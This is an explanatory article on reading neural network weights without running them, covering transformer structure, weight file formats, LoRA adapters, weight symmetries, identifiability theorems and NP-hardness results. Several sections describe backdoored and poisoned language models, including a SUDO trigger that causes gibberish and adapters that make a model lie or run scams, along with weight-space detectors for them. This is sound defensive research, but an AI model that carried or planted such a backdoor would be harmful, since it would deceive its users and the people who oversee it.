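# Static analysis of neural network weights: why it is hard and what can be read from them

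## What a weight file contains and what it means to analyse it without running it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The developer then saves the weights to a file, and anyone with that file and suitable software can run the network on new inputs.

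Static analysis of weights means drawing conclusions about a network from its weight file, without running the network. Dynamic analysis, the more common way to study a network, means running it on inputs and examining the outputs or the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes. One complete run on one input is called a forward pass.

Much of the interest in analysing weights without running the model comes from security. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, point out that methods based on activations work only on inputs someone has supplied. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase, an investigator who doesn't know the phrase can run the model for months and see nothing odd. The cause of the misbehaviour is still in the weights, so a good enough method for reading weights could find it without guessing the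 phrase.

### The weights of a small layered network

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, used a network for recognising handwritten digits that is small enough to write out. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, then two hidden layers of 32 units each, then 10 outputs, one per digit. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming in by a matrix and adds a list of constants called biases. The hidden layers then apply a fixed nonlinear function to every result. With ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers by zero, the whole network is

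h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)
y = W₃h₂ + b₃

where x is the image and the largest entry of y marks the network's answer. W₁ has 32 × 784 = 25,088 entries, W₂ has 1,024 and W₃ has 320. With the 74 biases that makes 26,506 parameters. After training on 60,000 images, a network of this shape classifies 96.7% of the test images correctly.

The first matrix is fairly easy to interpret, because the 784 numbers in one row of W₁ can be arranged as a 28 × 28 picture showing where ink pushes that unit up and where it pushes it down. The rows of W₂ can't be read this way. The entry in row 5, column 17 gives the effect of unit 17 in the first hidden layer on unit 5 in the second, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know what either unit responds to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) describes this as a recurring problem in understanding networks, since every weight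 can be inspected but it is hard to work out what the values represent. Analysis is also harder because there are a great many connections and because units often influence each other through several layers instead of directly.

### The weights of a transformer

Language models use a more elaborate architecture, the transformer. It processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) fully describes a small transformer trained to predict the next character of a text. The model has four blocks in sequence and represents each token as a vector of 384 numbers.

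The first matrix in a transformer is the embedding, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The software looks up the row for each token in the text and uses it as that token's starting vector. Each block then adds to the vector in two steps.

The first step is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The small transformer has six attention heads per block. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix, giving three shorter vectors of 64 numbers. To calculate how much position 50 draws on position 20, the head takes the dot product of the query at 50 and the key at 20 and divides it by √64. The softmax function turns the scores for position 50 and all earlier positions into proportions that add up to one. The head averages the value vectors in those proportions, and an output matrix converts the result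 back to 384 numbers. The query and key matrices therefore determine how much information comes from each position, while the value and output matrices determine what that information is.

The second step treats each position separately. It is a small layered network, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose first matrix expands the vector from 384 to 1,536 numbers and whose second matrix shrinks it again. Between the two comes GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. Leaving out biases, a block computes

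x ← x + W_O · Attention(LN(x))
x ← x + W_down · GELU(W_up · LN(x))

where LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling with a few learned constants of its own. After the last block an output matrix converts the final vector into one score for each token that might come next.

The four blocks contain 64 arrays, or tensors, and about 7.1 million parameters, of which two thirds are in the MLPs. Large published models have the same kinds of parts, but the parts are bigger and there are more of them. They often add a "gate" matrix to each MLP.

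### What the file gives away and what it leaves out

Safetensors, a widely used format from the company Hugging Face, shows how bare such a file can be. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is a piece of text listing the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor. The rest is raw numbers. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* prints one entry from the header of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019:

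`"h.10.ln_1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [768], "data_offsets": [223154176, 223157248]}`

This is the first layer normalisation in block 10 (counting from zero). It has 768 four-byte numbers, which matches the 3,072 bytes between the two offsets.

Multiplying out each tensor's shape and adding the results gives the parameter count. Hugging Face does this for models on its site by fetching only the headers, and gets 176,247,271,424 for the language model BLOOM without downloading its roughly 350 gigabytes of weights. The total can include constants that were never trained. The GPT-2 header adds up to 137,022,720, whereas the usual figure for the model is about 124 million. The difference comes from twelve 1,024 × 1,024 tables of constants that keep each token from attending to later ones.

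The two dimensions of the embedding are vocabulary size and vector width, and an example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors* reads both in one line of code. Counting the block names usually gives the model's depth. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, has 78 ordinary layers numbered 0 to 77, but its files also contain tensors for a "layer 78". A forum thread, *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, identifies this as an extra prediction component. The model's separate configuration file was needed to settle the matter.

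Other facts, such as the number of attention heads, cannot be determined from the shapes. A conversion script in the archive of Debian, a Linux distribution, has a fallback for Llama-family models that lack a configuration file. It gets the vocabulary size, width and depth as described above, but calculates the number of attention heads by dividing the width by 128, with the comment "guessed". For the small transformer described earlier, this rule would give three heads instead of six. Software that split the same 384 rows into three groups would compute a different function from the same weights.

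The activation function is missing for a similar reason. ReLU and GELU have no parameters, so swapping one for the other changes nothing in the file. The numbers also don't include the tokenizer, the table that links row 4,071 of the embedding to a particular piece of text. The header gives the precision of the stored numbers, but not the precision of the arithmetic used when the model runs. The small numerical differences this causes often matter little. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) rounded all the weights of some small image classifiers to three decimals and found that test accuracy moved by at most 0.33 points, though an average like that can hide a change on one input.

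Some formats store more information about the model. GGUF, specified in *gguf.md* from ggml (a library for running models), was created partly because its predecessors did not record which architecture a file belonged to. A GGUF file names the architecture and can also store the head count, the normalisation constant and the tokenizer. But the name "llama" only refers to a program written elsewhere, and the specification lists storing the computation itself as a future extension. In studies of static analysis, the analyst is therefore usually given the layer formulas along with the weights.

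### The comparison with software

Programmers have long analysed software without running it, and neural networks are similar enough to software for the comparison to be useful. Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that executes the program, and its activations to the computer's memory during execution. Parameters and compiled programs are both long lists of numbers that look like noise in a viewer.

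Weights are harder to analyse than a compiled program. In a compiled program, each instruction has a fixed meaning, which the processor's manual documents. Jumps and branches divide the program into parts, so an analyst can often see which part handles a given case and ignore the others. Decompilers turn the instructions back into something like the original source code. A weight matrix has no equivalent of these aids. The number 0.08 in row 12, column 40 means "multiply by 0.08", and its significance depends on what the activations on either side of it stand for. In an ordinary network, nearly every weight takes part in every forward pass, so there are no branches to follow. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, are a partial exception.) The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* adds that a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had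 a source written as text.

The matrix format alone doesn't make weights hard to read. A weight matrix can hold a readable program if someone writes one into it, though training generally doesn't produce one. Researchers at MIT asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, to write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout directly, with no training. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were non-zero. Goworek and colleagues, who repeated and extended the MIT work, gave two other language model sessions a Breakout network that Astra had written. Both sessions translated the network into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A network trained for such games in the normal way uses nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08.

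*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) observes that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify its behaviour on all possible inputs. But a forward pass gives the output for only one input, and there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28 × 28 images with 256 shades of grey. The digit network's 26,506 parameters determine its output on every one of them, so they also determine the answer to a question such as "is there any image on which this network fails badly?", but that answer is hard to extract. Extraction is harder still because many different weight settings compute the same function, and for some questions theorems rule out any efficient method.

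The instructions in *Same Fix, Different Weights* give a sensible definition of static analysis, under which the analyst may do any calculation on the weights except running the network or any layer of it. This allows multiplying two weight matrices together but rules out feeding an input through the network, even with pencil and paper. One half of *Weight Oracles* is not static analysis by this standard, because Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to carry out the forward pass of tiny transformers from their weights, which it did with 99% accuracy.

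### Fine-tuning, adapters, backdoors and two measures

Most models in circulation began as copies of another model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually much less than it was first trained on. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general language model on medical questions. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference.

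LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction. In the notation of *Weight Space Representation* (2026), the adapted matrix is W′ = W + BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. If W is 384 × 384 and r = 8, A and B together have 6,144 entries, about 4% of the 147,456 in W. People share A and B as a separate file, called a LoRA adapter, which others can add to their own copy of the base model.

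Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches vectors threefold in one direction and leaves the other direction unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping the two rows doesn't change them, which is useful because the order of a network's units is arbitrary. The product BA in the LoRA example has at most eight singular values above zero. If one is much larger than the rest, the adapter changes the model mainly along a single direction.

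A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and the trigger is the input pattern that switches it on. In an experiment by Goworek and colleagues, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, after which the poisoned model produced gibberish. Adapters are an obvious place to hide a backdoor, since users download them from strangers. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that checks the geometry and singular values of the weight difference for traces of backdoors, without using input data or running the model.

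Detectors like this give each model a suspicion score, and AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the usual measure of how good the scores are. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

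A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Kabra and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 for one type of backdoor, but at a threshold that catches 94% of the backdoored models, their detector also flags 20% of the clean ones. If one model in a thousand on a public site had a backdoor, that threshold would produce about 200 false alarms for each backdoored model it caught.

### Five levels of access

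The MIT researchers who ran the Breakout experiment also reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can "natively" read the weights of other networks. According to Goworek and colleagues, the programmer Matthew Honnibal objected within days that the phrase covered very different set-ups. Only three of the experiments used raw weights alone. All those on language models also used Python, and one used forward passes. Much of the field is vague in the same way, so it helps to distinguish what an analyst might have to work with.

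1. The weights and the layer formulas, nothing else. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's language model, every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text and with no tools. It recognised that two of them came from CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. But it still gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, with less confidence, after Ahmed had scrambled the values within each array. An input of 32 × 32 pixels and ten outputs are already a strong hint.

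2. A reference model in addition, meaning a trusted model, usually the one from which the suspect descends. Goworek and colleagues supplied a base model and two adapters, one of which made the model lie or run scams. GPT-6 Astra picked out the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 trials, where guessing would average 16.

3. Other models with known labels. Atkinson retrained part of a small image network 60,000 times, each time to recognise one class out of a thousand. A second network, trained on these examples, then named the class from the weights of new cases and was right 71.3% of the time. The method depends on having a large collection of networks that closely resemble the suspect.

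4. Permission to run trusted models. Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about the weights of transformers with roughly 2,000. The suspect itself never runs. Their method needs level 3 as well, since the reader learned from about 4,400 small models with deliberate but harmless defects.

5. Permission to run the suspect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests one detector of this kind, which tries out an adapter on a set of probe inputs and works only if the probes come close enough to the unknown trigger. This is dynamic analysis. The same work also tests a static detector based on the size and singular values of BA.

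Claude is also a running model at level 1, but there it takes the place of the human analyst and has no other help. Computing tools are a separate matter. An analyst who can multiply matrices by machine has no more information about the suspect network than one who can't, but can do far more with that information. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of language models as auditors of medical prediction networks, compares auditors with the weights but no tools, with the weights and a calculator, and with a calculator and only the network's predictions.

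### Three kinds of finding

Some of the things analysts have learned from weights are facts about the file, such as parameter count and depth. Apart from the traps described above, these are easy to read reliably.

Others are facts about how the model was made, such as which data went into it, how long training lasted, and which model it descends from. One network in Ahmed's experiments had stopped training after only three updates, and Claude correctly inferred about three from the running averages that certain layers keep. These averages start from standard values and move by a fixed fraction at each update, so their distance from the start indicates the number of updates.

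Behavioural properties describe what a network outputs on some set of inputs, for example that it writes gibberish whenever a certain word appears. These properties matter most for safety, and it is easy to mistake a finding about a model's history for a finding about its behaviour. Goworek and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each, one of them poisoned throughout training with the SUDO backdoor. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs. It cited the embeddings of a few very rare tokens, which had clearly been trained in one model and still looked freshly initialised in the other. Astra was right about this difference in how the models were made, but it wrongly named those tokens as the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the attackers had drawn from the entire vocabulary. None of the ten answers mentioned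 SUDO.

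## Why different weights can compute the same function

Behaviour is hard to read from weights partly because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weight file but not the network's output for any input. Such a change is called a symmetry. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes how symmetries sort all possible weight settings into classes whose members compute the same function. Training ends at one member of a class, and which one depends partly on the random starting weights.

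### Symmetries of a layered network

Reordering hidden neurons works in any layered network. If P is a permutation matrix, which shuffles the entries of a vector, the change is

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change the function the network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings. In the digit network, each hidden layer has 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, and the two together have about 7 × 10⁷⁰. Each MLP in the small transformer has 1,536 hidden neurons and about 10⁴²²⁹ orderings. The inputs and outputs must keep their order because each position has a fixed meaning outside the network, such as pixel 5 or the digit 7.

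ReLU adds a second symmetry. For any positive c, ReLU(cu) = c·ReLU(u), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c gives different weights that compute the same function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) notes that this only works for ReLU and other functions that scale in the same way. It doesn't work for GELU. In a gated MLP, however, the output of one matrix doesn't pass through the nonlinear function, so even with GELU, each row of that matrix can be multiplied by any non-zero factor if the matching column of W_down is divided by the same factor.

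Networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function common in older networks, have a second symmetry, the sign flip. Since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. Combined with the n! ways to order the neurons, this gives a layer of n tanh neurons 2ⁿ · n! equivalent versions.

### A worked example

The table below shows three versions of a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no output bias. The second version swaps the hidden neurons. The third also scales the neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) up by a factor of 10 and the other down by a factor of 2.

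| | Original | Swapped | Swapped and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (1, 2), (3, −1) | (3, −1), (1, 2) | (1.5, −0.5), (10, 20) |
| b₁ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| W₂ | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | −2, 0.2 |
| Output for x = (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of the six weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.87 |
| Norm of the six weights | 4.47 | 4.47 | 22.51 |
| Singular values of W₁ | 3.19, 2.19 | 3.19, 2.19 | 22.36, 1.57 |

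The norm is the square root of the sum of the squares. For the input (2, 1), the original hidden neurons give 4 and 6, so the output is 2·4 − 1·6 = 2. In the last version they give 3 and 40, and the output is again −2·3 + 0.2·40 = 2.

The swap leaves the mean, the norm and the singular values unchanged, but the rescaling changes all three. An analyst who took a large norm as a sign of something unusual would flag the third network but not the first, even though both compute the same function.

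### Symmetries of attention

Attention allows much more freedom, because a head never uses its query and key matrices separately. The score between positions i and j, leaving out the division by √64, is

(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

so only the product W_QᵀW_K matters. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W_Q by SW_Q and W_K by S⁻ᵀW_K (the inverse of S, transposed) gives the same product, because the two insertions cancel. The value and output matrices have the same freedom: W_V becomes SW_V and W_O becomes W_O S⁻¹. Reordering the heads also changes nothing.

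*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) counts the parameters that this makes redundant. In the small transformer, S is a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,096 entries, and the query and key matrices of one head together have 49,152, so one twelfth of those parameters are redundant. In general the share is 1/(2H) for H heads of the usual size. If the keys have a bias, it is also redundant, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output.

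LoRA adapters also have this symmetry, since A and B affect the model only through their product BA. This is a good reason to base a backdoor detector on the singular values of BA instead of those of A and B.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The score then contains W_QᵀR W_K, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. To leave the score unchanged at every distance, S must commute with all the rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that S must then be made of 2 × 2 blocks, each of which rotates and scales one pair of coordinates. For a head of width 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in S from 4,096 to 64. The freedom between value and output is unchanged because no rotation is applied between those two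 matrices.

Whether normalisation restricts the symmetries depends on where it is applied. Layer normalisation before a block acts on the incoming vector, so, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) explains, it doesn't interfere with rescalings between paired matrices inside the block. Some models also normalise the queries and keys themselves, computing LN(W_Q x)·LN(W_K x), as described in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024). A general S then no longer cancels, but W_Q can be multiplied by any positive number without adjusting W_K, because the normalisation removes the factor.

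Rotating the residual stream, the vector that passes from block to block, can also leave the network's function unchanged. An analyst multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation Q and adjusts every matrix that reads from it to undo Q. This works only if normalising a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalised vector. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, meets this condition because it divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which rotation can change. *KroQuant* (2026) tested both by rotating random vectors, normalising them and rotating them back. The results differed from ordinary normalisation by at most 0.000002 for RMSNorm and by as much as 0.92 for layer normalisation.

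Both kinds of normalisation usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, its gain, and unequal gains rule out most rotations. With RMSNorm, moving the gains into neighbouring matrices makes all rotations possible again. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite layer normalisation so that the same method works. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which changes are still possible if the gains are not moved. The coordinates can be reordered with either kind of normalisation. Their signs can flip independently with RMSNorm, but only all together with layer normalisation. Sweeney applied random changes of the permitted kinds to seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, and no output score moved by more than 0.00013. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses layer normalisation,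 moved the scores by up to 105.8.

### When the function determines the weights

For tanh networks, the symmetries above are essentially the only ways that different weights can compute the same function. Sussmann proved in 1992, as Sweeney recounts, that two irreducible networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons compute the same function only if one is a reordered and sign-flipped copy of the other. A network is reducible if, for example, it has a neuron that contributes nothing or two neurons that could be merged into one.

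Fefferman and Markel extended the result to deep tanh networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*. Their theorem requires that no weight or bias is zero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that no two weights leaving the same neuron have a simple ratio such as 2/3. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions.

ReLU networks are messier. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two neurons in every hidden layer and a single output. They proved that for each such architecture there is at least one network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. (The comparison is with other networks of the same architecture, apart from a negligible set of degenerate ones.)

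Their proof uses the fact that the graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at folds. A neuron in the first hidden layer makes a fold where its input crosses zero. With two inputs, this fold is a straight line, and its position gives the neuron's incoming weights and bias, up to a common factor. A neuron in the second layer also makes a fold, but it bends wherever it crosses a fold from the first layer. If enough folds cross, one can tell which ones belong to the first layer, work out that layer's weights, remove the layer and repeat the process on the next. If they don't cross, there may be no way to tell which layer a fold came from. Phuong and Lampert constructed a network with enough crossings, which is enough to prove the theorem, but a trained network may not have them.

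Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Their result holds for a set of weights with positive volume instead of a single example. They also showed how additional "hidden" symmetries arise. For example, if two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them can change slightly without changing the function. So can all the incoming weights of a neuron that stays inactive by a margin on every input.

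To see how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random networks of each of several sizes and estimated the number of independent ways that small weight changes could alter each network's function. A network that reaches the theoretical maximum probably has no hidden symmetries. With four layers, 25% of networks of width 5 reached it, 48% of width 10 and 66% of width 15. With six layers, the figures were 1%, 3% and 5%. Hidden symmetries are clearly not rare, but these networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to real models.

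Neither theorem covers the digit network, which has ten outputs and hidden layers narrower than its input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a more general theorem that does. It shows that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region of weights where reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries. The number of independent parameters is therefore the total minus one for each hidden neuron, which for the digit network is 26,506 − 64 = 26,442.

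Grillo and Montúfar also constructed networks that have hidden symmetries even though no smaller version could compute the same function, so pruning useless neurons isn't enough to remove these symmetries. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives examples of networks that have hidden symmetries even though no pair of consecutive layers has any. According to *Flat oceans* (2026), complete descriptions of the symmetries exist for tanh-type networks, shallow ReLU networks and one family of three-layer ReLU networks. For transformers, Tran and colleagues have a complete description for a single attention layer with rotary encoding, provided its matrices have full rank and no two heads compute the same scores. They know of none for a whole deep model.

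### Statistics and comparisons that survive

A single weight has no meaning by itself. In the worked example, the 1 in the top left corner of W₁ became a 10 in the bottom row without changing the function. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes more generally that if a symmetry can change a quantity computed from a network's internal representations, that quantity is a property of the particular weights and not of the model's function. The paper applies this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys according to the angles between them. Those angles depend on S, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that behave identically.

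One remedy is to use only quantities that no symmetry changes. For attention, these include the products W_QᵀW_K (W_QᵀRW_K if the model uses rotary encoding) and W_O W_V, which also help in working out what a head does. For a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights along each path from input to output. In the worked example, the paths through one neuron give 2·(1, 2) = (2, 4) and those through the other give −1·(3, −1) = (−3, 1). All three versions of the network give these same two vectors.

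Yao and colleagues discuss the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the norms and angles of those weights are real facts about them. They agree, but such facts depend on the training procedure as well as the function. Norms and angles can therefore be good evidence about a model's history, but they are weak evidence about its behaviour, especially if somebody has a motive to hide something. This is because rescaling a backdoored network changes its norms and leaves the backdoor intact.

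The other remedy is to put every network into a standard form before analyzing it. In the worked example, one could rescale each neuron until its outgoing weight is 1 or −1, then sort the neurons by their first incoming weight. All three versions become W₁ = (2, 4), (3, −1) with biases 0 and 1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Morrow's similar method for attention splits the singular values of the query–key product evenly between the two matrices and leaves only order and signs undetermined.

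Sorting neurons works well for exact copies but is fragile for networks trained separately, because a small difference in one weight can change the order. Researchers therefore usually match the neurons of one network to those of the other. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three ways to do this, one of which uses only the weights. That method scores how similar each neuron in one network is to each neuron in the other, then uses a standard algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total score without trying all n! possibilities. Reordering one layer affects the scores in the next, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairings stop changing.

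A good match should make it possible to average the two networks. Ainsworth and colleagues did this with ResNet image classifiers trained independently on CIFAR-10. After matching the networks, they could move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other without a rise in the loss, the error measure that training minimises. They also found a case where this does not work.

Matching often fails for large transformers. Tran and colleagues matched heads by comparing their query–key and value–output products, then looked for the best S for each pair. This worked when they retrained only the first attention layer. When they retrained whole models, it worked on small datasets but not on ImageNet or the larger text collections. The models may really be different, or the matching may have missed the right alignment, and no one can currently be sure which.

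Matching two networks can fail if the method leaves out some of their symmetries. Sweeney scrambled the residual stream of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with random reorderings and sign flips, then tried to undo the scrambling using the models' activations, so this was not static analysis. A method that ignored signs matched just under half of the coordinates correctly, because a flipped coordinate looks like the worst possible match for its true partner. Allowing for sign flips raised this to 100%.

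Matching is much less of a problem for models with a common ancestor. Sweeney found that fine-tuning mostly leaves coordinates in place, whereas only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner between separately trained models such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. A suspect model's own base model is therefore a valuable reference, because subtracting its weights compares each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Subtracting the weights of an unrelated model mostly compares unrelated neurons.

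### What is left without the symmetries

The theorems above apply only to networks that agree exactly on every input. Two networks that classify handwritten digits might agree on every image of handwriting they are ever given but disagree on random noise. They then compute different functions, so no symmetry turns one into the other, and putting both in standard form may not make their weights look alike.

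Even for a single network, the standard form is only a tidier version of the same problem. The worked example becomes

y = ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1)

which is short enough to understand completely. The digit network reduces to a formula of the same type with 26,442 constants. For any given image, each of its 64 hidden neurons is either on or off, and once that pattern is fixed the output is a simple weighted sum of the pixels. But there are up to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, such patterns, and finding out which of them can occur is itself hard. Grigsby and colleagues remark that it is generally impractical to write down the function a network computes, and removing the symmetries doesn't change that. With a perfect standard form, an analyst could tell whether two files contain the same digit network, but would still not know whether a few stray pixels in one corner make it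 read every digit as a 7.

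## Theorems on what no efficient analysis of weights can decide

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary computer program and always decide correctly whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It does not apply to the digit network, because the theorem depends on programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory. The network does the same fixed amount of arithmetic for every image and then stops, and the number of possible images is finite. Someone with enough time could run it on all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ of them and settle any question about its behaviour. The same goes for a language model with a limit on input length. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length inputs.

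There are faster methods than trying every input. If pixels may take any value between black and white, linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can determine whether any image fits a given on/off pattern of the digit network's hidden neurons and also produces the output in question. Checking all 2⁶⁴ patterns at a million per second would take about 585,000 years, and every extra neuron doubles the time.

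So the questions are decidable, and the difficulty is how much computation they take. In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. The theorems below mostly concern such algorithms. They also apply to algorithms that run forward passes, so an analyst who may run the network faces the same limits as one who may only read the weights.

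### Finding one input

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved the basic hardness result for ReLU networks. Given a network and a set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, such as "every pixel outside the top left corner is blank, and the score for 7 is the highest", it is NP-complete to determine whether any input meets all the conditions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

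The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃), each made of three variables or their negations. The task is to find values of 0 (false) and 1 (true) that make every clause true. A single ReLU neuron is enough to test this clause. Since "not x₃" is 1 − x₃, the test is

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = 1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

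If at least one part of the clause is true, the quantity inside the ReLU is zero or negative and the result is 1. Only x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 makes the whole clause false, and then the result is 0. Adding the same test for a second clause, (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃), gives

y = 2 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | First clause | Second clause | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
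| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If every input is 0 or 1, y reaches 2 exactly when both clauses are true. In the last row, every variable is ½, so the three parts of any clause add up to 1½ and every clause passes. Even a contradictory list of clauses would then seem to have a solution, so the proof has to restrict the inputs to 0 or 1 using only linear conditions.

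To restrict each input to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues added two neurons per input, which compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for some small ε. For x between 0 and 1, this sum equals ε only at the two ends and is 0 from x = ε to x = 1 − ε. Their printed proof required only that the sum lie between 0 and ε, which x = ½ also satisfies. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this part of the proof was faulty and repaired it. Requiring the sum to be exactly ε excludes every value except 0 and 1.

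Sälzer and Lange also repaired the half of the proof that shows solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues had argued that one can check a proposed input by running the network on it, but this fails if the only suitable inputs have an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead check a proposed on/off pattern of the neurons, since linear programming can then find a suitable input of manageable length. It follows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, by trying every pattern. This can still be impractical, because 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ possible patterns.

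A 3-SAT problem with a thousand clauses becomes a network with a thousand clause neurons, plus two neurons for each variable. The clause neurons all have incoming weights of −1, 0 or 1, and an analyst could label each of these neurons with the clause it tests. The labels would not make it easier to decide whether y can reach 1,000. Interpreting neurons is therefore only part of the difficulty of predicting behaviour from weights, and a complete and correct account of every neuron might not remove the rest.

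Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for simple networks with one hidden layer and one output. They proved the same for networks whose weights and biases can take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

### Counting inputs and finding circuits

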